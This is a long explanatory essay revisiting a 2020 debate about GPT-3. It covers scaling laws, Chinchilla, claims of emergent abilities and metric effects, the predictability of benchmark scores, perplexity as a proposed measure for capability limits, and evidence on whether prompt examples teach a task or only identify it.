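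Finnveden warned against reading too much into the average, because his weighting of the tests was arbitrary. Google had not reported PaLM's loss on GPT-3's test text, so he had to estimate it from the model's size and training data. He also noted that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend based on 2020 models, so only matching the trend might be slightly disappointing. Still, PaLM was a much larger model from another company, and its results matched his curves on average.

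### What Chinchilla changed

To estimate PaLM's loss, Finnveden had used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which a group at DeepMind had just revised. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computing power into a larger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

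L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the term for model size comes to about 0.06 and the term for data to about 0.25. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would have had a loss only about 0.06 lower than GPT-3's. To test their rule, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

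Nostalgebraist welcomed the Chinchilla result, which had changed how developers should divide their computing power between larger models and more data. In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), nostalgebraist did the same arithmetic for Gopher and concluded that data, not size, was now holding language models back. Nostalgebraist also called most of the recent landmark models "wastefully big" and warned that nobody knew how much usable text was left, especially in specialised areas such as computer code.

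It also weakened the evidence in the GPT-3 appendix for both sides. The graphs show what happens when a model gets bigger but its training data stays the same, and by 175 billion parameters the shortage of data had become the larger problem. That shortage, as well as the model's design or size, could have caused a line to flatten.

Finnveden later redrew his graphs with the new formula and added GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced in March 2023. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the tests he was tracking. GPT-4 beat his expectation on ARC, matched it on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a description, and fell short on Winogrande and DROP, the test of counting and calculating from a passage. The average was again on trend, but four tests, most of them nearly solved, are weak evidence.

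### Sudden abilities and strict marking

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) gave researchers a much larger set of tasks on which to look for jumps. It introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from about 450 contributors. Larger models generally scored better. Improvement was often gradual on tasks that relied heavily on knowledge or memory, and more often sudden on tasks that had several steps or brittle scoring that gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

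PaLM's developers looked for jumps on 150 of these tasks. They projected the scores of two smaller versions, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, in a straight line to 540 billion. On about a quarter of the tasks, the full model beat the projection by more than ten points. The average could therefore rise smoothly even when scores on many individual tasks jumped, as dxu had suspected.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it just by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's ability to add numbers was one of their examples, and they found others in models from Google and DeepMind. They did not explain the jumps, but noted that the choice of metric might be partly responsible.

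Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took up that possibility in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time (0.80^5). If it gets each token right 95% of the time, the figure is 77%. A modest improvement on each token more than doubles the score, and the effect is stronger for longer answers.

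They tested this on GPT-3 models by giving the same arithmetic answers partial credit, based on how many tokens would have to change to make an answer correct. Most of the sudden improvement became a smooth rise. Larger sets of questions also showed that the smaller models did better than chance, though a short test would have scored them at zero. In BIG-bench, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities came from two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the correct option was the model's top choice.

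The original GPT-3 scores allow a rough version of the same check. Suppose that a three-digit sum has three digits in its answer and that the model gets each one right independently. The cube root of its score is then its accuracy per digit:

| Parameters | Three-digit sums correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 20% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
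| 175 billion | 80.2% | 93% |

The implied accuracy rises much more evenly than the score. But it still hardly changes up to 6.7 billion parameters, then more than doubles between 6.7 billion and 13 billion. The assumptions are crude, because carrying a 1 makes the digits depend on each other and about half of the answers have four digits. Even so, strict marking seems to explain only part of the jump in arithmetic.

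ANLI is harder to explain this way, because the model only has to choose among three options. A small change in the probabilities can still change many of its choices at once, but Brown and colleagues did not publish the probabilities for their models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared the loss and task scores of several models at many points in training. On some tasks the models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and then improved, even when the metric gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, which supports the main assumption behind Finnveden's graphs.

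The metric critique makes jumps easier to foresee for researchers with the right measurements, but it didn't help anyone in 2020 who had only the published scores. It also doesn't make the jumps less important to someone using the model. A calculator that gets 44% of digits right is useless for sums, while one that gets 93% right is beginning to be useful.

### What became of the flat tasks

WiC was the clearest case of a flat line, so it is the best test of dxu's argument. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Chinchilla, given one example, did no better than guessing, but the largest PaLM model beat guessing. That model had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and took about eight times as much computation to train. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 was bad at comparing sentences because it processed text in only one direction. PaLM also processed text in only one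 direction, so that limitation did not make the task impossible.

dxu was therefore right that a task could look hopeless at 175 billion parameters and still yield to a larger model of similar design. But the flat line was also partly a result of the prompt, which nostalgebraist later called severely suboptimal. A commenter in the original thread reported that someone had closed half the gap on WiC simply by rewording it for GPT-3. Some of the ability was there already, and the graph had failed to show it.

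Scores also kept rising on other tasks that nostalgebraist had called flat and expected to improve little further. Scores on ANLI rose sharply with PaLM. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3 had scored 36.5 with examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 80.9 with three examples. That was still below the 89.1 that the best specialised system had reached by 2020, so nostalgebraist's expectation of a lasting gap held up longer on this test than on most.

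None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because the later models also had more data and better training methods. The comparisons are evidence against the view that a transformer couldn't do the tasks with a prompt, but they can't show what GPT-3 would have scored if only its parameter count had increased, which is the question the original graphs were about.

### Predicting one score at a time

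Average performance over many tasks has been much easier to predict than performance on any single task. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, covered 36 models of 11 designs whose training computation differed by up to a factor of 100,000. Overall performance followed a fairly smooth S-curve on BIG-bench and on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. A 2024 version by Epoch's David Owen tested how well such curves predict the performance of models trained with ten times more computation. The average error was about 6 points for a combined score on hard BIG-bench tasks, but about 18 points for individual tasks.

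Developers can make better predictions with their own measurements. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. No one had predicted nearly as much about GPT-3, but OpenAI still described some abilities as hard to predict.

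Lourie, Hu and Cho reported less encouraging results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with the loss, and found a nearly linear relationship, after a simple transformation, in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the pattern completely.

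That figure describes fairly small models, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for them to show a trend. It is still evidence against expecting any particular task to improve as smoothly as the loss. Nostalgebraist made this point in 2020 when comparing the smooth loss curve with the uneven results in the appendix, but wrongly inferred from those results that most tasks would gain little more.

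### Loss as a limit on AI

Loss became central to the argument again in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a common measure of how capable AI models are. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only make use of that intelligence. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which carries the same information as loss, and to use it in shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, going back to GPT-3.5.

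Pachocki's view of prediction is close to the one Gwern defended in 2020, but it now had a practical purpose. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such a limit has to be expressed as a number, and perplexity was the available measure.

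The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected responses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of intelligence. He quoted Kokotajlo, who had written the top comment under nostalgebraist's post six years earlier and now thanked OpenAI for the data. Another respondent, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, and a lower loss reflects some of those gains.

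The most detailed reply came from Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of limits would need to make up for them. He also stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

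OpenAI did not train GPT-3 further after pre-training, so the model's loss reflected all of its training. The second stage teaches current models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. It can raise a model's scores, but the base model's loss stays the same. Even without more training, scores can depend heavily on how a model works through a problem. Google's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* post reported that PaLM solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems when the examples in its prompt included the intermediate steps. Without those steps, it solved fewer than one in five.

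In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens without any fall in loss. He tracked the scores of downloadable reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on code instead of web pages.

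If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether it would hold, particularly under a cap, when developers would have to put all their effort into other improvements.

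## Whether examples in the prompt teach a task or only identify it

With no examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right. With one example it got 99.6%, and with 50 it got them all. The examples may have taught the model something about adding (task learning) or only shown it that addition was wanted (task recognition). Brown and colleagues defined their terms to cover both. Nostalgebraist thought the difference mattered a great deal and that arithmetic was a poor way to investigate it.

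### The argument from addition

Nostalgebraist called this part of the paper "insufficiently theorized". If GPT-3 was working out the sums rather than recalling them, it might have formed a model of ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text, or it might have a general ability to follow formal rules, with ordinary arithmetic as one case. A model with the general ability could also handle a "fake arithmetic", in which the plus sign stands for some other operation, as long as the prompt made the operation clear. Nostalgebraist guessed that GPT-3 was probably doing some of each.

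A model that knows only ordinary arithmetic should gain almost nothing from 50 examples. It can only add when it sees a plus sign, so it doesn't need to be told that the sign has its usual meaning. A general reasoner does need examples, to identify which of a huge number of possible formal systems to use. But if GPT-3 was a general reasoner, OpenAI had found something much more important than a good score on sums. Nostalgebraist called this possibility "wild", since it would mean that a model trained only on text had acquired a kind of general intelligence unrelated to language. Nostalgebraist asked why, if Brown and colleagues believed that, they had not made it the highlight of the paper.

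Nostalgebraist's best guess was that "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" was making a more modest claim, that training teaches the model how to add and the prompt only identifies addition as the task. Addition is a bad test of this, because anyone who can add will recognise an addition problem at once. By the fiftieth example, no sensible alternatives remain. Nostalgebraist could think only of "trollish formal systems" that match addition 98% of the time, or in which "52" secretly means 37.

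### How fast examples can identify a task

A short calculation supports the point about the fiftieth example. Suppose that a model starts out giving a 1% probability to the task being addition and 99% to everything else. Suppose also that each example is 100 times as likely if the task is addition as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by 100:

- Before any examples, the odds are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%.
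- After one example they are 100 to 99, or about 50%.
- After two they are 10,000 to 99, or about 99%.
- After three they are 1,000,000 to 99, or about 99.99%.

Even if each example were only twice as likely under addition, 14 examples would raise the probability of addition above 99%. The trollish systems are harder to rule out. A rule that agrees with addition on 98% of problems will match 50 random examples 36% of the time, so 50 examples shift the odds against it by a factor of only 2.7. The paper's prompts therefore contained far more examples than a model needs to identify addition, but far too few to exclude rules that nearly match it.

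The calculation is a small case of a theory that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, which treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on that approach and describes a model's output as inference over "latent concepts", which are hidden descriptions of what kind of text the prompt is. In symbols, where x is the prompt, y the output and c a concept:

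p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) × p(c | x), summed over all concepts c

Examples can quickly change the last factor, which is how strongly the prompt points to each concept. The factor before it is what the model would write if it were sure of the concept, and that depends heavily on its training.

Whether the formula describes recognition or learning depends on the range of concepts. If the concepts are a list of tasks that appeared in training, choosing among them is recognition. If they include every rule in some large family, most of which were never applied in the training data, then choosing the right one from examples is what most people would call learning. Nostalgebraist was in effect asking how wide GPT-3's range of concepts was, and whether the model could carry out the unfamiliar ones.

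### What GPT-3's scores suggest

If a model only has to recognise a task, its scores should rise a lot with the first example or two and little after that. They should usually rise more slowly if it has to work out an unfamiliar rule. The scores below are for GPT-3 except where the table names a smaller model. "Many" means 50 examples for sums and 100 for words.

| Task | No examples | One | Many |
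|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Two-digit addition, 13 billion parameters | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been cycled ("lyinevitab") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagrams with the first two and last two letters in place | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
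| Anagrams with only the first and last letters in place | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Words spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The results for two-digit addition fit recognition almost perfectly. One example produced nearly all the improvement, and the other 49 added 0.4 points. The 13-billion-parameter model's results are even harder to reconcile with learning, since more examples should not make a model that is learning addition worse at it. Its accuracy rose from 15.4% to 73.0% with one example, then fell to 55.5% with 50. The 6.7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 19.6% with one example and 11.9% with 50.

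Longer sums are harder to explain if examples only identify the task. A single example is enough to show that the task is addition, yet adding 49 more nearly doubled GPT-3's score on four-digit problems. Perhaps the extra examples helped it apply an unreliable skill more consistently by repeatedly showing how long the answers were and how exact they had to be. That would fall somewhere between recognizing the task and learning to add from scratch. Brown and colleagues were cautious here too, writing that the weaker scores with fewer examples suggested that adaptation to the task mattered, "or at the very least recognition of the task".

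The scrambled words are the paper's best evidence for learning, because GPT-3's scores started low and kept rising well after the first example. The puzzles are hard for a model that reads tokens instead of letters. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that an ordinary word might be one or two tokens, while its scrambled form might be five or six rarer ones, and that neither set of tokens directly gives the spelling. Solving an anagram also requires a search, because no fixed rule turns the scrambled letters back into the word.

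But the last row of the table is evidence against a general ability to learn rules. Spelling a word backwards is about the simplest rule on the list, and a hundred examples make it clear, yet GPT-3 got fewer than one word in 200 right. Tokens make reversal difficult, but they make the other puzzles harder too. So examples helped GPT-3 with some unusual rules and not others, and how clearly they showed the rule doesn't explain the difference.

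### An already competent translator

Researchers could separate the two explanations more cleanly with translation, because the examples in a prompt can't be teaching the model French. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, therefore asked whether a better-worded prompt could replace the examples.

They tested French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public. The BLEU scores below are for the larger model, which they took to be the 13-billion-parameter version. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translator's, and higher is better.

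| Prompt | No examples | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 paper's format, scores as published | 22.4 | 31.4 | 38.3 (K = 64) |
| The same format, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 (K = 10) |
| "French:", the sentence, then "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 (K = 10) |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

With the plain format of two language names and colons, ten examples raised the translation score by a tenth of a point, and one example made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model had treated the example as the start of a story that the next sentence should continue. They concluded that examples often locate a task the model has already learned, and that the GPT-3 paper had badly underestimated what the model could do without them.

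The prompt about the masterful translator contains no example or instruction, only a hint about who is writing. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) uses it to show that a model can adapt to a cue about a role as well as to a description of the task.

Reynolds and McDonell's evidence is limited because they studied only one task in detail, and even Brown and colleagues thought the ability to do that task must come from pre-training. They couldn't rerun the 64-example prompt, and its published score of 38.3 is still the highest in the table. Their reruns also scored lower than the published results for the same prompts, for reasons they couldn't identify. The experiment shows that examples can be unnecessary, but leaves open whether 64 of them would have improved results with the plain format.

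A pseudonymous writer called janus followed up these results in a blog post, *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*, which nostalgebraist described at length in the 2021 draft on larger models. Janus had noticed that when the model failed without examples, it often failed completely, printing a blank line or another French phrase instead of attempting a translation. A model that translates everything badly can get the same average score as one that translates well half the time and does something else the other half. Janus ran an experiment to distinguish these cases, and the results seemed to confirm that the model translated about equally well with or without examples when it attempted a translation. On this account, the examples identified the task for a model that could already translate.

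Janus also questioned the paper's claim that larger models are better at learning from their prompts. Brown and colleagues had found that examples helped larger models more. But larger models also gained more from a prompt that only described the task, compared with a control prompt that gave no information about it. The description accounted for a larger share of their final performance, and the examples for a smaller share. Nostalgebraist compared the paper's claim to praising a friend's sharp hearing because she always catches what she missed when you repeat it.

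Whether examples teach a task or only identify it affects how to read every chart of few-shot scores against model size. A larger model may be better at the task, better at guessing which task the prompt is asking for, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Nostalgebraist thought people usually attributed the whole improvement to better ability at the task. In a later review of the original post, nostalgebraist wrote that the word "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion and that the evidence against meta-learning had grown, which was right for translation.

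### The case for reasoning

Several commenters under the original post thought that GPT-3 was the general reasoner nostalgebraist had called wild. One called the arithmetic results among the most revolutionary of the decade, and said that GPT-3 was "literally smart enough to figure out what addition is with those 50 examples", while most people had needed more than 50. But in the paper's tests, GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit sums right with no examples in the prompt, so it had not worked out addition from the examples.

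Another commenter made a more careful argument. GPT-3 scored much higher when the prompt contained many examples than when it contained none, and it had received no further training in between, so the improvement must have happened while it was reading the prompt. The commenter inferred that the model could detect and repeat arbitrary patterns of growing complexity. That inference goes too far, because scores would also rise if the examples only helped the model recognise a familiar task, which also happens during reading and doesn't change the model's parameters.

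In a third reply, a commenter argued that before seeing any evidence, people should expect general reasoning to be about as difficult as recognising images or playing chess. People tend to think of it as the hardest ability, the commenter wrote, because machines would need it to match human intelligence, and that seems far away. But the most useful abilities are not necessarily the hardest to get. GPT-3 had succeeded at sums, analogies and made-up words, and a general reasoning ability would explain all of these at once. The commenter asked whether GPT-3 ever gave an answer that something with "a shred of general reasoning ability" would not give.

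### Fake arithmetics

Nostalgebraist answered with a test. Researchers should compare GPT-3's performance on ordinary arithmetic with its performance on various fake ones. If general reasoning was behind its success at real sums, nostalgebraist expected three results:

- It would do about as well on fake arithmetic as on the real kind, or somewhat worse but not vastly so.
- It would at least do far better than random guessing.
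- Its scores would depend more on how complex a fake system was than on how closely the system resembled real arithmetic.

The last of these best distinguishes general reasoning from remembered arithmetic. A general reasoner should find a simple rule easy even if it is nothing like addition, whereas a model that relies on remembered arithmetic should do best on systems whose answers happen to resemble those of ordinary arithmetic. Nostalgebraist also ruled out some of the commenters' evidence. The question was whether the model could pick up formal systems unrelated to English, so analogies and invented words were irrelevant, though word scrambling might be relevant.

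The commenter who had asked for counter-evidence agreed that the test was worth running, but said that a fair prompt should state that the operation was made up, use a symbol such as "@" for it, and give several worked examples, so that the model would not treat it as ordinary arithmetic. The commenter did not expect GPT-3 to reason better than a ten- or eleven-year-old, since its training text contained little mathematics.

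dxu raised a different objection, which was that many people would fail this test. Puzzles in which someone has to work out an unknown operation from a few cases are common in IQ tests precisely because people differ so much at them. If failing such a puzzle proved that GPT-3 had no general reasoning, it would prove the same about a substantial fraction of humanity. This is a fair objection to using the test as a pass mark. It has less force against the comparison that nostalgebraist proposed, in which the model's own score on ordinary sums is the standard.

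### Addition in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues ran something close to this test. They gave four language models the two-digit additions from the GPT-3 paper, but in other number bases. In ordinary base-ten addition, a column carries when it reaches ten. In base nine it carries at nine, so 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with 3 left over. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that understands it should need to change only one number.

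Each model did 1,000 problems per base. The prompts named the base and gave no examples. These are the scores when the models answered directly, without writing out any steps:

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3% | 6.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| Claude | 22.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 6.6% | 32.4% |
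| PaLM-2 | 6.4% | 2.2% | 98.7% | 3.4% | 23.4% |

All four models added almost perfectly in base 10, but three of them failed almost completely in base 9. To check whether the models were just misinterpreting the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked them for the next whole number after a given one in each base. GPT-4 answered at least 90% of these questions correctly in every base, so it could identify where the digits ran out, but it usually failed to apply this when adding in bases 9 and 11.

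These scores are mixed by nostalgebraist's conditions. GPT-4 did far better than guessing, which would almost never produce the right sum, but its score in base 9 was less than a quarter of its score in base 10, which is vastly worse. The pattern across bases fits neither of the possibilities that nostalgebraist had contrasted. A general reasoner should have scored about the same in every base, because adding is about equally complex in all of them. Resemblance to base 10 didn't help either, since GPT-4 scored worst in the closest bases, 9 and 11. It did better in bases 8 and 16, probably because programmers use them and they appear more often in text. The familiarity of the base mattered most, which suggests that the ability came from training.

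The picture changed when Wu and colleagues put examples in the prompt. They tested this on GPT-4 only. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the examples included the steps as well as the answers:

| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 44.0% | 57.8% |
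| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 85.8% | 100% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

The base 8 results look like recognition, since one example closed almost the whole gap. In base 9, the model seems to have learned from the examples. The prompt had already named the task, so the examples weren't needed to identify it, but the score still more than doubled over 16 examples and rose with each doubling of their number. Familiarity with the base mattered less as examples were added. By the end, the scores for bases 9, 11 and 16 were within two points of one another, although base 16 is much more common in text than the other two.

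With 16 examples, GPT-4 arguably met nostalgebraist's condition of being somewhat but not vastly worse, but Wu and colleagues emphasised the remaining gap. The gains were levelling off, and they doubted that more examples alone would close the gap. They also found that a single example made GPT-4 worse in bases 11 and 16, and suspected that the letters these bases use as extra digits contributed.

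The experiment differs from nostalgebraist's test in important ways. Base nine is unusual but not invented, and GPT-4's training data surely covered number bases. The worked steps showed the model the procedure, so it did not have to infer the rule from answers alone, as it would with a made-up "@". GPT-4 was also a later model than GPT-3 and had been trained further to follow instructions. The results show that a 2023 model could use examples to do an unfamiliar calculation much better, but they can't establish what GPT-3 was doing with its 50 sums in 2020.

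Addition was one of 11 tasks in the study, and the others had similar results. In one, GPT-4 had to judge whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal, where guessing would be right half the time. When it reasoned step by step, it was right 87.8% of the time under the normal rules but 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, even though it could state correctly where every swapped piece stood. In another task, it drew conclusions from a set of premises, and its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. This drop was much smaller than the one in chess, and more like what a person might show.

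Wu and colleagues also considered dxu's point about people. They accepted that people might do worse under strange rules if they had to answer quickly, but thought that most could find the right answer with enough time to reason and correct themselves. They did not test this. A model's scores under normal and altered rules tended to rise together, which suggested that some of its skill carried over, and they concluded that the reasoning and reciting of their title can exist side by side in the same model. Nostalgebraist had suspected the same of GPT-3's arithmetic. Altered number bases have remained a standard test, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the same bases, with problems such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base eight.

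### Wrong labels and larger models

In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested whether models learn a task from the examples in a prompt or only recognize it. They gave GPT-3 and other models examples of classification tasks, such as marking a review as positive or negative, but chose the labels at random. This lowered the models' performance only slightly, though it should have ruined it if they were learning from the examples how to tell the categories apart. The examples were still useful because they showed the format, the kind of text to expect and the set of possible answers, which was most of what the models needed for these tasks.

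This is strong evidence for recognition, but only on tasks that the models could already do. A model that can tell a good review from a bad one is unlikely to be misled by a mislabelled example. A better test is to make the labels consistently wrong, so that the prompt clearly demonstrates the opposite of the usual rule.

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was marked "negative" and every negative review "positive". Small models mostly ignored the examples and gave the normal answers, while the largest models followed them and gave the reversed answers. Larger models were also better at using labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings could be learned only from the examples.

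Jane Pan and colleagues combined the two methods in the same year. A model given random labels can only recognize the task, while one given arbitrary symbols used consistently must learn the pairing. They found that small models could already recognize tasks, and that this ability improved little with size or with more examples. The ability to learn pairings appeared in larger models and improved with more examples. If that is right, Brown and colleagues' claim about larger models was partly justified, though not by the translation scores or the two-digit sums.

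However, a model has to learn very little to reverse a label. It still uses its existing ability to judge reviews and only has to swap the labels. Following reversed labels is therefore good evidence that a model can use information from its examples to override what it learned in training, but weak evidence that it could learn an invented arithmetic.

### How a fixed network could learn

Research on how transformers work has greatly weakened one reason for doubting that a prompt can teach a model anything, namely that the model's parameters stay the same. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of the attention layers that find an earlier appearance of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If a made-up name came before a particular surname earlier in the text, the model can predict the surname the next time, even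 though the pair was never in its training data. Induction heads formed early in training, at about the moment when the models suddenly became better at using earlier text. This mechanism takes in new information from the prompt by copying patterns, which falls well short of working out a rule.

Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in the same year that a transformer can do more than copy. They trained small transformers from scratch, using only lists of numerical inputs and outputs, each generated by a different random function. Given a list from a new function, the model predicted the next output about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a straight-line relationship. Because the function was new, the model could not have recognised it from training.

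MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* describes research that offers a possible explanation of how models learn from examples in the prompt. The research found that networks similar to large language models can contain smaller linear models in their hidden layers, and that the large network could train the small one on a new task with a simple learning algorithm. This training takes place in the network's temporary activity as it reads, without changing its parameters.

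These results partly answer a commenter in the 2020 thread who wanted to train a model of GPT-3's size on only a few hundred sums, to see whether it could reason without having learned language. A transformer can learn from examples without any language, but Garg and colleagues trained theirs specifically to do this, on one narrow family of functions at a time. GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text, so the results show that its design allows it to learn a task from examples, but not that it acquired this ability from that text.

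Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, went further and questioned whether the parameters stay the same in any important sense. A transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. They proved that running a block with a prompt gives the same output as running it without the prompt after a small, simple change to that network's parameters. A prompt therefore acts like a brief round of training whose effects last only while the prompt is present.

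The equivalence makes it harder to insist that only a change of parameters counts as learning. But it applies to any context the model reads, so a prompt that only identifies a task, such as a bare instruction to translate, has an equivalent parameter change just as 50 solved sums do. Dherin and colleagues explain how a model could learn from its prompt, but finding out how much it learns still requires experiments.

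### With hundreds of examples

In 2020 one commenter noticed that GPT-3's scores on longer sums had not levelled off and wondered what 500 examples might do. Nobody could test this because GPT-3's prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens. By 2024 some models could take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, and several groups tried prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* remarks that this work had begun to move few-shot learning beyond a few examples.

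Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that performance on many tasks kept improving well beyond the usual handful of examples. With enough examples, the model also overcame biases from its pre-training, such as giving the normal label when the examples reversed it, and learned to classify long lists of numbers by rules that had no meaning in ordinary language. Recognition can't explain much of this, because by the calculation with odds of 100 to 1, three examples should be enough to identify the task with certainty, yet the gains continued over several hundred more.

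Adrian de Wynter argued in the 2025 paper *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense. But in a large set of experiments that tried to account for memorisation and prompt wording, he found that models had limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. Their accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks. A general reasoner of the kind nostalgebraist described in 2020 would treat such tasks alike, as it would treat base nine and base eight.

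## Whether prompting would stay worse than fine-tuning

Nostalgebraist's plainest forecast in the 2020 thread was about few-shot prompting as a practical tool: "I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred." On this view, fine-tuning on a few days' worth of labelled data would give better scores than any prompt, with a model that cost far less to run.

dxu thought this clashed with something else nostalgebraist had written, that nobody should be surprised when a better text predictor does better on language tests. If prediction keeps improving, why would prompted scores stay below fine-tuned ones? Nostalgebraist answered that even GPT-2 already grasped most of what the tests measured, and that fine-tuning was the better way to bring it out. The two views are consistent, but only if small models really do hold most of the knowledge.

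### Matching a much smaller model

In the 2021 draft, nostalgebraist noted that on most tasks GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which was some 500 times smaller. Fine-tuning BERT had become so routine that software could do it automatically on an unfamiliar dataset. Nostalgebraist concluded that much smaller models already had these abilities. More prompting could not show whether GPT-3 was far smarter than its prompted scores could show or whether the extra parameters had added hardly any intelligence, which would be a dramatic failure of scaling.

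The obvious objection is that BERT-Large learned from many more examples. Nostalgebraist replied that the difference was often modest, because some well-known tests provide only a few hundred examples for fine-tuning. Three of the eight SuperGLUE tests are that small: CB has 250 training examples, COPA has 400 and WSC has 554.

But these three tests don't support the argument. With 32 examples, GPT-3 beat BERT-Large by 92.0% to 70.6% on COPA and by 80.1% to 64.6% on WSC, and lost only on CB, by 75.6% to 83.6%. It also won by 19 points on ReCoRD, where BERT-Large had about 100,000 training examples. BERT-Large's biggest win was on WiC, where it had about 6,000 training examples. GPT-3 was far ahead on several tests despite the similar averages, so the averages can't show that BERT-Large already had all of GPT-3's abilities.

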